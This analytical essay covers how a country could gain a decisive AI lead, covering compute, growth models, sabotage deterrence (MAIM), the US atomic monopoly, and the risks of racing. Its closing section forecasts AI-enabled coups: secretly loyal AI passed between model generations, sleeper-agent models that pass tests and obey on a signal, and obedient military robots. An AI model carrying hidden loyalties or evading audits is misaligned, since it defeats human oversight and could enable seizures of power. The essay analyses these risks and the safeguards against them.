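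The evidence on allies and trade is firmer. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI, 2026). America therefore owes its lead in computing power partly to another democracy, while Huawei's output depends heavily on access to foreign memory chips. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. But reliance on Taiwan also makes a war over the island dangerous for everyone who uses its chips. Export controls could also reduce goodwill towards the United States. The November rule introduces licence requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with exceptions for American-owned customers. CNAS advises Washington not to constrain other countries' choices unnecessarily.

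Open societies may also attract more talented people, but autocracies can compete by offering money. Von Knebel notes that Chinese chip firms have recruited engineers from Taiwan and South Korea. Skilled people are still a bottleneck in AI development, but if AI takes over AI research, a country's ability to attract researchers will matter much less. This would probably be one of the first advantages open societies lose.

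### An early event and a late one

If such an event happened in the next few years, an open society would probably hold the strongest position. The United States has better models than China and about seven times as much computing power, and its main suppliers are friendly. This advantage may grow for a while. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Huawei would make only about 11% as much AI computing power as Nvidia, even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as it could get at home. But looser export controls or a war over Taiwan could change that within a year or two.

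The outcome of a late event is harder to predict, partly because the lead belongs mostly to one country. If the world's computing power were spread evenly over ten democracies, the free world would lose a tenth of it if one fell. As things stand, the fall of the United States would give an autocrat most of it. If a country has a 1% chance of losing its freedom each year, it has about a 90% chance of still being free after ten years, but only 37% after a century. Automation could raise that yearly risk by weakening citizens' bargaining power, and a century would also give autocracies time to catch up in computing power.

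History is not very reassuring either. States have existed for about five thousand years, but democracy has been common for only the last two hundred. After considering this record and the effects of automation, one researcher estimated a roughly four-in-five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies a thousand years from now than today. The estimate assumes that at least a million people still exist then and largely govern themselves, and the researcher cautioned against taking the number too seriously.

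Commenters found two weak points in the forecast, the first of which is its historical comparison. Some trends did reverse after a couple of centuries, such as democracy in ancient Greece and the witch hunts of early modern Europe, but the spread of Christianity and of Islam has lasted far longer. Nobody has counted how often trends reverse and how often they last, and one commenter would stay closer to even odds until somebody does.

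The second weak point is that automation may not have enough time to erode democracy. It can do so only while humans still run their own affairs, and the period between full automation and the end of human control might be very short. The forecaster agreed that the length of this period matters a great deal. Political systems also change slowly even under pressure, as the long coexistence of North and South Korea suggests.

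Timing matters just as much for interrupting events. If full automation led to such an event within a few years, open societies would still have the lead they had built up beforehand, and their citizens' loss of bargaining power would have had little time to change who governed. If several decades passed first, the country with the most machines might no longer be a democracy, even if it had been one when it built them. This all depends on how likely a democracy is to become an autocracy, though. If the risk were 1% per century instead of 1% per year, the leading country would have a 99% chance of staying free for the first hundred years, and the main danger of a long wait would be that an autocracy overtook it.

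## How one country or bloc could gain a decisive lead

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology or in other ways, that is large enough to achieve "complete world domination". A country can have this advantage without using it. An ordinary lead, however large, leaves rivals some way to defend themselves. The United States has a far bigger economy than North Korea and thousands more nuclear warheads, but it still cannot safely invade because North Korea could respond with nuclear weapons.

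A country might turn an ordinary lead into a decisive one by inventing weapons its rivals cannot counter, or by growing its economy until the rest of the world's hardly matter. Either would require AI to speed up research or growth so much that a short head start became a huge gap. The present American lead of a few months in AI models is far from decisive and would have to grow to become so.

### Weapons that rivals could not answer

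The military route begins when AI takes over AI research. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call this an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation of AI without human help. They argue that the country that started one could pull far ahead of a rival that had been only months behind, and become the only country with superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all mental work. It would then use this AI to design weapons. These could include missile defences, drones and cyberweapons, but Hendrycks and Khoja think the ability to develop and field new weapons faster than anyone else would matter more than any particular weapon.

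If research ran at 100 times its usual pace, a six-month lead would equal fifty years of ordinary progress, roughly the time between the biplanes of the 1920s and the guided missiles of the 1970s. Factories would not speed up as much as research, though, so a military advantage would also depend on how quickly the new designs could be built.

Even fifty years of progress would not be decisive while rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. The leader would have to destroy those weapons before rivals launched them, or intercept nearly all of them in flight. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives a reason defenders might adapt too slowly. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry American nuclear missiles, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. The navy plans to use the class until late in the century. An opponent whose research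 ran at ten times the normal pace would make more than a century of progress in the time it takes to build the first submarine.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that any AI could cancel nuclear deterrence. In his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he points out that an attacker attempting a disarming first strike would have to find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher, airborne bomber and hidden store of warheads at about the same time, and could never rehearse the whole operation. If the strike required a thousand separate steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success, the chance that all of them would succeed would be only 37%. Backups would improve those odds, but the attacker would still have to guess what they were.

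The defender can also make the problem harder in many ways, even without advanced AI. It can multiply decoys, cut its control systems off from outside networks, or move missile submarines into Lake Baikal or Lake Superior, where enemy vessels cannot hunt them. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because a desperate state could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities beforehand, as smugglers now do with drugs. Fearon concedes that AI able to control people's minds would defeat these countermeasures, but there might then be more serious problems than nuclear weapons.

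Fearon's argument is strong when a defender sees the danger coming and has time to prepare, but weaker when a rival pulls ahead secretly within months, because most of the countermeasures take longer than that. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, expect the major powers to reach each milestone too close together for anyone to exploit the gap, but a recursion could prove them wrong. A decisive military lead therefore probably requires both a very large gap and considerable surprise.

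Nuclear weapons also protect only the nine states that have them and the allies for whom those states would fight. A leading country or bloc that did not dare attack the other nuclear powers might still overrun or intimidate most of the world. That would fall short of a decisive strategic advantage, but it could be enough for an autocracy to absorb many of the remaining open societies.

### Outgrowing everyone else

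The economic route involves no attack and might not break any international norm. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), a self-described speculative essay by Tom Davidson, explains how it could work.

In recent history countries have doubled their output about every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their outputs stays the same, so if the American economy is eight times the size of the British one today, it will still be eight times the size in a century. AGI could change this by letting a country turn output directly into more labour, in the form of AI systems and robots. That labour would produce more output, which would pay for more labour, so growth would get faster as the economy got bigger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

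The essay represents this kind of growth with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is the economy's output at the start, *t* is the time that has passed, and *k* is a constant. It follows from assuming that the growth rate is *k* times current output, so that an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Output becomes infinite when *t* reaches 1/(*kY*₀). No real economy could do that, so the equation can only describe the approach to this limit.

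Suppose two economies that do not trade start with outputs of 60 and 40, and the larger one initially grows at 10% a year. Its limit is then ten years away.

| Years passed | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The smaller economy nearly triples in ten years, which would be exceptional by ordinary standards, but still ends up with 2% of the total. Most of the change comes late, so the result depends on how far the acceleration goes before a shortage of energy or materials stops it. By the last row, the larger economy is due to double again in under three weeks. Davidson thinks mental labour and physical infrastructure could both plausibly double within weeks once technology approaches its limits.

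Countries that trade freely grow together, so a country's ability to outgrow others depends on the size of its trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it cut itself off, the countries that produce the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

The United States might gain a decisive lead through economic growth. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar gain would take the American share to about 70%. A 25% share cannot grow eightfold, but the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's could rise from 1:3 to 8:3, which would make the American share 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

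However, no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on companies in many countries, including the Dutch firm ASML, whose machines print the circuits. A leader that stopped trading would have to reinvent much of this technology. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third. This would leave the leader's share unchanged but, in the equation, triple the time left until the limit. A break at the start of the example would extend the larger economy's remaining time from ten years to thirty, while a break near the end might extend it from five weeks to fifteen. A leader would therefore do better to wait, decouple gradually, or use the threat of a break to negotiate terms of trade that let it pull ahead.

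All this assumes that a break would hurt both sides equally. If the larger economy's output fell from 60 to 20 while the smaller one's fell only from 40 to 20, the larger economy would lose its lead.

Davidson finds copying the hardest objection to answer. Countries behind the frontier can buy a product and take it apart instead of making the discoveries themselves. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century partly because they could adopt technology that already existed. AI companies copy one another too. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that improved when it had more computing time to reason, the announcement itself made similar systems much easier to build. Anyone who can rent a model can also train another one on its answers.

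A government that wanted to keep its country's lead would have to stop its own AI companies from selling abroad. Davidson gives the example of American AI teaching German workers to make advanced robots in German factories. Both sides would gain enormously, because most of the world's workers, machines and raw materials are outside the United States. But Germany would have the robots, and any robots that those robots built. If Washington banned such deals, American AI companies would lose a lot of revenue and might lose their customers to Chinese competitors.

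One critic of the essay replies that the leader would move too fast for copying to matter. If AI made research and industry run 100 times faster, engineers elsewhere would still take months to dissect a new product and build their own, and by then the original would be obsolete. Spies would also learn less, because no human would know the secrets. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a long enough head start and its neighbours did not attack or blockade it.

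How much copying would help the rest of the world keep up depends on which AI it can use. If German firms could rent a model almost as good as the leader's, copying would speed up about as much as invention. If their model were six months out of date while progress was accelerating, copying probably would not keep pace. Even then, the rapid gains in software might run out while factories and robots still took years to multiply, and the others could use those years to catch up. The disagreement is largely about how soon physical industry could start doubling every few months once superintelligence arrives, and nobody has good evidence on that.

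Countries might also hold back for fear of setting a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can cut off the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, and partners who foresee this may prefer to keep everyone in. Davidson thinks this fear often wouldn't stop them. A single country's government can stop its own regions from splitting off, and a bloc with a common ideology can expect to stay together. Some partners might use AI to make binding promises to one another, and others might take the risk, as people who stage coups do. But a common ideology might not hold a bloc of democracies together, because any member might stop being a democracy.

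Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country or bloc could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a deliberate, well-coordinated effort to block copying. Many Americans would dislike such an effort, since it would exclude other democracies and make the United States poorer in the short run. The most likely way this would happen is that the United States and its allies extend their export controls on chips to outgrow the authoritarian countries. Another is that a small group seizes power in a coup and uses obedient AI to run the government and the economy. A government that can forbid its companies to sell abroad has an advantage over one that has to persuade them, which may favour autocracies.

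A single company might also gain a decisive lead, though Davidson considers this unlikely. It would need a monopoly on the best AI and then more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. A company that acquired $1 trillion of machinery and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. If doubling took a year, as Davidson estimated for the period just after AGI, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion by then.

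A country that produced 99% of the world's output would still face the difficulty Fearon describes, because wealth alone does not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed state. That would probably remain true for a few years, but over decades, a country with about a hundred times its rivals' combined resources could keep trying new defences against nuclear weapons until one worked, or make its lead permanent by claiming energy and materials beyond Earth.

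### Whether an early lead lasts

Davidson's equation leaves out copying, so it cannot be used to work out how much copying would stop a leader from pulling away. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, presents a model that includes copying. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that reinforces itself, so that the follower cannot restore the balance in time to matter.

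The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in their computing hardware. In the simplest version, hardware is plentiful, investment responds immediately, and only two gaps matter. Once the initial head start is over, the quality gap *x* and the usage gap *z* change at the rates

*x*′ = *λ*₁*x* + *βz*

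*z*′ = *ρx* + *λ*₂*z*

The constants *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ describe how each gap would change by itself. Each is negative if copying and catch-up investment shrink its gap, and *λ*₁ is positive if better AI speeds up its own improvement. The constant *β* measures how much a bloc's AI improves through use, and *ρ* measures how strongly improvements in AI widen its use. The lead fades if *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are both negative and their product is greater than *βρ*.

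For example, if *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are −0.25, *β* is 0.05 and *ρ* is 0.1, then *λ*₁*λ*₂ is 0.0625 and *βρ* is only 0.005, so the follower catches up. If *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are −0.2 and both *β* and *ρ* are 0.9, then *λ*₁*λ*₂ is 0.04 and *βρ* is 0.81, so the gap widens even though each advantage would fade on its own. A follower can therefore copy quite fast and still fall further behind if the loop between using AI and improving it is strong enough.

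Sytsma ran the full model 4,000 times over twenty simulated years, with randomly chosen values and head starts of three months to two years. The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower. In the rest, the gap widened slowly, and after twenty years the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher. A longer head start barely changed how often the lead faded, but it made hundredfold gaps more common. When investment adjusted quickly, the share of runs with such gaps rose from 46% to 62%.

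These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range chosen for *λ*₁. The simulations draw it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in about five runs out of eight, which guarantees that the gap widens in those runs. The top of the range rests on rough assumptions about how much AI could accelerate AI research and how much of the gain rivals would fail to copy. Self-accelerating AI was present in 96% of the hundredfold gaps. In the roughly 1,500 runs without it, the lead faded more than half the time and became hundredfold in only 82. Sytsma's model therefore supports the conclusion that an early lead probably lasts if AI substantially speeds up its own improvement, and often does not otherwise.

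The follower's chances of stopping the leader also depend on whether AI accelerates its own development. Sytsma tested what would happen if the follower stepped in once the leader was five times as rich. Strongly restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and slowing its building of infrastructure prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-accelerating AI, but only 12% of those with it. Acting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%. Attempts to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets did much worse. However, a follower can only withhold what the leader needs from outside, and the United States and its allies currently control most of the supply of advanced chips.

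The model leaves out war, alliances and AI that fails or escapes control. Sytsma also cautions that such an economic advantage need not be permanent and does not automatically let the leader coerce anyone.

### How rivals might respond

A country that expected to fall hopelessly behind in AI might sabotage its rival's projects to prevent it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, an argument Hendrycks and Khoja restate and defend. According to the paper, states would threaten to sabotage any AI project that seemed to endanger their survival. They would start with spying and covert interference, then escalate to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Because every state's projects would be vulnerable, none would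 dare to pursue superintelligence alone. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

Countries have tried to sabotage rivals' nuclear programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's bomb project and cyberattacks on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. North Korea built its bomb anyway. AI projects may be easier targets for now, because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily, and because most AI companies have lax security.

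The critics doubt that states would know when to act. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, ask which step would prompt China to act. A country could also hide its project, spread it over many sites or rebuild what it lost. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research is a clear enough threshold, and that threats can work even when they are vague. For example, American generals have never said exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

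That answer assumes there is time for sabotage. *Refining MAIM*, from the research institute MIRI, notes that sabotage can only work if outsiders can detect a dangerous stage of AI progress and stop it before it is complete. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time, but one of their critics thinks it could take days or weeks.

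It is also unclear whether the threat would deter anyone. Researchers at RAND have pointed out that a country loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well continue and hope the project survives. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project against sabotage is expensive and slows it down, and that a country that does so anyway reveals its intentions. Fear of retaliation could deter the saboteur too. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

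*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to explain why a race for AGI might be less stable than a nuclear standoff. A first nuclear strike is worth attempting only if the prize is greater than

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

where *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* is the cost of trying. If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, the prize has to exceed 102 when the strike has an even chance of success, and 910 when it has one chance in ten. Secure nuclear forces keep *π* low, so both sides can afford to wait. In a race for AGI, the paper argues, the loser has nothing to retaliate with and waiting is not safe. But this assumes that the winner would dominate completely. If Fearon is right, the loser would still have its nuclear weapons.

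A state that cannot rely on sabotage might go to war instead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert interference, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja say that countries with weak AI industries, such as Russia, might be especially tempted by preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing their rivals' best models. Sytsma finds that a follower gains most by acting early, which adds to the pressure to act before knowing whether the danger is real.

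States have started preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt they would do so over AI. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, though this will become harder as AI improves. China may also have little interest in stopping an American project. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, suggests that it might let the Americans get to AGI first, steal what it could and try to put the technology to better use.

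Leaders' beliefs about AGI may matter more than what it can really do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise in which participants advising an American president learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it. Participants who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first recommended more aggressive action. Governments could therefore go to war over a decisive lead that nobody could have gained. To reduce this risk, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry resilient instead of racing flat out to be first, since a country that expects to survive coming second has less reason to attack.

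If mutual sabotage worked, no country would gain a decisive lead, and the spread of AI autocracy would continue. A ban on fully automated AI research would still allow surveillance and AI-assisted policing, which need less advanced AI if Reistad is right. In the earlier model with ten free blocs, if only a decisive lead could interrupt the spread, and a lead was as likely each year as the fall of any given bloc, there would be a 9% chance that all ten blocs would fall before a lead occurred. If sabotage then halved the rate of such leads, that chance would rise to 27%.

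If the threats failed and war followed, the effect would depend on what the war destroyed. Strikes that set both sides' AI back by a few years would only delay the outcome. An all-out nuclear war could destroy many of the states involved, both free and unfree. A limited war might wreck one side's data centres and spare the other's, creating the lead that the attacker had meant to prevent. At present the United States would be more likely to have some computing power left, because it has much more to begin with.

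## What the holder of a decisive lead would do with it

A decisive lead would give its holder the power to end the spread of AI autocracy, but countries use overwhelming power in very different ways. In 1991 an American-led coalition defeated Iraq's army in a hundred-hour ground war and then left Saddam Hussein in office. By 2003 American aims had changed much more than American strength, and the United States invaded again and removed him.

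### The choices open to a leader

| Leader | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | Subjugates every open society | Completion |
| Autocracy | Rules only at home | None: the spread continues |
| Democracy | Forces autocracies to become free | Reversal, if they stay free |
| Democracy | Denies autocrats the AI that keeps them in power | Reversal, if the ban covers every autocracy, old or new |
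| Democracy | Contains autocracies within their borders | Freeze, if open societies also stop falling from within |
| Democracy | Leaves other countries alone | None, unless the leader makes its own freedom permanent |

An autocrat who wanted his regime to last forever would have a strong reason to seek world rule, because free countries might one day catch up with him. When Finnveden and colleagues argue that a regime could be permanent, they assume that nobody can challenge it. But some autocrats settle for less. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, points out that Stalin imposed communism on all of Eastern Europe except Finland, which stayed a democracy but took care not to antagonize Moscow.

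If the leading autocrat did not try to conquer other countries, open societies could still fall to their own strongmen, and he could change his mind at any time. But he might deny powerful AI to everyone else to protect his lead. That would also keep it from would-be dictators abroad, so the rest of the world might stay free for as long as he allowed it.

A democracy that tried to force autocracies open could fail, because past attempts have had mixed results. West Germany and Japan became lasting democracies after the Allies occupied them, but in Afghanistan the Taliban returned to power in 2021 after twenty years of American military presence. AI might make an occupation cheaper, but it would not by itself give the occupied country a government that its people could run and would want to keep.

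Denying autocrats AI would not require occupying their countries. A ruler who lost his automated police would need human ones again, and they could desert him. But if Reistad is right that surveillance and internal security can run on less advanced AI, the ban would have to cover much more than the most advanced systems. It would also have to apply to any democracy that turned autocratic later. If the holder of the lead supplied the world's chips and models, it might manage this by cutting off any country that stopped holding free elections. If it could stop new AI autocracies but not disarm the established ones, AI autocracy would freeze at its existing extent.

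### What the United States did with its atomic monopoly

The nearest historical test is the period when only the United States had atomic bombs. By the dates in Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, it lasted from 16 July 1945 to 29 August 1949. A democracy held the most destructive weapon ever made, and its main rival was Stalin's dictatorship.

American officials considered several ways to exploit their atomic monopoly. A history published by OSTI, the US energy department's scientific information office, reports that James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, wanted to use it to make the Soviets more manageable. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had hoped it might push Russia towards individual liberty, but by September 1945 he had given up the idea. Stimson argued in a memorandum to President Truman that if Washington demanded internal change as a condition of sharing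 the weapon, the Russians would resent it so much that change would become less likely.

Others favoured threats. The philosopher Bertrand Russell hoped that the United States could threaten the Soviets with war until they accepted world government or international control of atomic energy, according to Perkins (1994). *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, by another scholar, stresses that Russell meant the threat to prevent a war. The United States proposed international control in the Baruch Plan of 1946, but did not threaten to attack if the Soviets refused. The Soviets rejected the plan.

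Some officers wanted to go further. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how a board set up to evaluate the atomic tests at Bikini advised in December 1947 that the United States should be ready to strike before an enemy could do it significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider this and marked the relevant paragraphs for him, but preventive war never became official policy. In 1950, after the Soviets had tested their own bomb, General Orvil Anderson publicly recommended attacking them, and the air force chief of staff removed him as head of the Air War College. In a broadcast that September, Truman called preventive war "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries" (Truman Library, 1950).

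One reason for this restraint is that the monopoly was weaker than it sounds. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter, counts nine American bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In mid-1948 the assembly teams could prepare only two bombs a day, so preparing 50 would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a simulated attack after taking over the bomber force late that year, no crew hit its target. American planners thought the Soviet army could overrun continental Europe in two to six months.

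They also did not expect bombing to make the Soviets surrender. Gentile cites a 1949 military study predicting that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of the country's industry but might strengthen its people's will to fight. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret policy paper of April 1950, likewise concluded that an atomic attack would not make the Kremlin give in. It added that a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" and would make it hard to build a decent international order afterwards.

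The Office of Net Assessment study considers the moral objection the most important. It argues that American leaders could have built more bombs and kept a larger army if they had wanted the option of attacking. That is a fair point, but leaders who expect a long monopoly have little reason to hurry. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviets would need twenty years to build their own.

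Stalin became more careful while only the United States had the atomic bomb. He withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946 and dropped his demands on Turkey when the West resisted. But he also blockaded West Berlin in 1948, kept control of Eastern Europe and hurried to build his own bomb. The American monopoly helped deter him from war, but it did not make him give up anything he considered vital.

The United States' restraint during its nuclear monopoly is only weak evidence of how a democracy would use a decisive lead in AI. It declined to start a war that would have killed enormous numbers of people and might well have failed. If AI let it disable a rival's weapons quickly and with few deaths, the military and moral objections would be weaker. No autocracy has held a nuclear monopoly, so there is no autocratic case to compare. The Office of Net Assessment study predicts that Hitler would have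 used such a monopoly to conquer the world, but leaves open what Stalin, or even Churchill, would have done.

Containment, the policy Washington did adopt, might work less well a second time. *NSC 68* proposed to build up the free world until the Soviet system changed from within, which took four decades. An AI autocracy would have closed off the usual ways such regimes fall, so a democracy that contained one might wait forever.

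### The case for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded an AI-focused investment fund, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that democracies must reach superintelligence first. He compares a lead of one to three years with the coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. The coalition's technology was twenty to thirty years ahead, and it lost 292 people while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give an advantage large enough to destroy even a rival's nuclear forces, though Fearon doubts this. He argues that a dictator with superintelligence could conquer other countries and would never have to fear a coup or revolt at home.

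The essay also makes a more modest argument for freedom. Nobody knows for certain which values are right, so it is better to live in a world that can discover and correct its mistakes. A comfortable lead would also make AI development safer. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to make sure it could control its systems, while a country two months ahead probably would not dare.

Aschenbrenner proposes that once it is clear the United States will win, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal rather than try to liberate them. They would accept limits on dangerous technology in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in their affairs. At best, this would freeze autocracy at its existing extent, since the promise would protect existing autocracies from foreign defeat. It would not stop a democracy from falling to a coup. The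 weaker side would also have to trust a promise that the United States could break with impunity.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the company that makes the Claude models, has a narrower aim. It argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in the most capable AI. To achieve this, the paper recommends that Washington stop chip smuggling and China's use of chips in foreign data centres, prevent Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American models, and promote American AI abroad. In the paper's hopeful scenario for 2028, democracies set the rules for AI, have more leverage over Beijing and leave Chinese AI firms with few customers outside a small group of autocracies. In its other scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind and help autocrats automate repression.

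Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies, which would hold back its Chinese competitors and help it sell abroad. That is a reason to look for support from people with less to gain, though it does not make the argument wrong.

In the hopeful scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, and China does not match that year's American models until 2029 or 2030. Whether such a lead would be decisive depends on how much AI was speeding up other research. If military research ran ten times faster, a lead of 12 to 24 months would equal 10 to 20 years of ordinary progress, which is still less than the coalition's advantage over Iraq. Without acceleration, the lead would have to keep growing for much longer to become decisive.

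CNAS is more cautious. Its support for a democratic lead is quite limited, because it doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance and warns that a race could lead to war or disaster. It recommends that the United States keep its technology from helping China's AI development, but also that it open diplomatic channels with China about AI. It also wants Washington to rehearse when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from building AGI, and to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China builds it first. CNAS has ties to the industries concerned, since its donors have included defence contractors and technology companies.

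### What critics say about racing

Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, doubts that either the United States or China will gain a lasting lead, because Chinese laboratories have stayed only months behind. Drexel, a fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank in Washington, also doubts that a lead would spread American values by itself. American engineers designed the internet to resist central control, yet China turned it into a powerful tool of surveillance and censorship, with help from American companies. A democracy that held the lead and relied on its technology to open up autocracies might strengthen them instead.

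The more serious worry is preventive war. Aschenbrenner admits that, at least initially, the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous". Supporters of a lead answer that a close race is dangerous too. Anthropic argues that companies with a rival just behind them feel pressure to release models before testing them properly.

Both sides may be right. The pressure to cut corners is probably greatest when the race is close, and the temptation to attack grows as one side pulls away. Export controls, for example, can widen a lead without making the leader rush, which should reduce the risk of accidents, but they also give the country falling behind more reason to fear the future.

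### How a free leader could lose its freedom

Even if a democracy won the race safely, it might not remain a democracy. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Coups have been rare in such countries partly because they need the help of many people, most of whom would refuse. The paper describes several ways AI could remove that obstacle.

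The most open way to use such a lead is to replace people with AI systems that obey one leader. Suppose that during a crisis with a foreign rival, an army hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both the law and his orders without settling which comes first. Some robots may then carry out illegal orders that human soldiers would have refused. Strikes and civil disobedience would achieve little afterwards if AI could also do the participants' work.

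The head of an AI company that had replaced most of its engineers with obedient AI could also tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and the army might eventually buy one of them. It would behave perfectly in every test and obey him only when he decided to act. Researchers have already built small demonstration models, known as sleeper agents, that hide a goal until a particular signal appears.

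Finally, a few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves. Someone with sole access to millions of superintelligent systems could have them plan a takeover, hack the army's robots or design new weapons, with no human staff to raise the alarm. The plotters might not need to control most of the armed forces, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions by keeping the rest of the army from intervening. Exclusive access would also make it easier to build secret loyalties into AI systems and harder for outsiders to find them.

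A successful coup in the leading country would matter far more than one anywhere else, because the new ruler would inherit that country's lead. Forethought warns that such a ruler might take control of the rest of the world and hold it indefinitely. Solving the alignment problem would not prevent this, since the plotters would want AI that reliably does what it is told.

All of this is a forecast. Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, which would require AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as weapons design and strategy. The first two routes would also require governments or armies to rely heavily on that AI. Forethought thinks that safeguards could make the risk very low. Independent auditors could search AI systems for hidden loyalties, several companies could supply the army, and the law could forbid any one person to command enough military AI to stage a coup. But a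 leader planning to seize power might remove these safeguards first.

Some of the safeguards also conflict with the pursuit of a lead. The risk is much higher if one project is far ahead of all others, so Forethought advises governments not to merge their AI projects unless they must to reduce other risks. It also wants developers to share their best systems with several independent groups. But a government in a race will be tempted to concentrate its computing power in one secret project and let very few people see what it can do. An alliance could share a lead among several democracies, but it would lose some speed and secrecy.

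A dominant democracy would have to be much harder to overthrow than an ordinary one to avoid bringing world autocracy closer. In the earlier example of ten free blocs, each with a 1% chance of falling every year, the last bloc falls after about 290 years on average. Suppose instead that one bloc gains a decisive lead and protects the other nine perfectly, but still has a 1% yearly risk of a coup, after which the new ruler would conquer the other nine. All ten would then fall together after 100 years on average, about a third of the time, even though the expected share of free blocs at any given date would be the same. To keep the average at 290 years, the leading bloc would have to cut its own risk to about a third of 1% per year.

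### How much the leader's regime matters

Democracies do not always behave as Truman said they should. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly over weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. President George W. Bush called the invasion preemption, while critics called it preventive war. Democratic restraint also depends on many people being able to object. In the 1940s, advocates of attacking the Soviet Union had to persuade officials, soldiers and voters, and most of those they approached dismissed the idea. A president whose AI could plan and fight a war would need far fewer people to agree.

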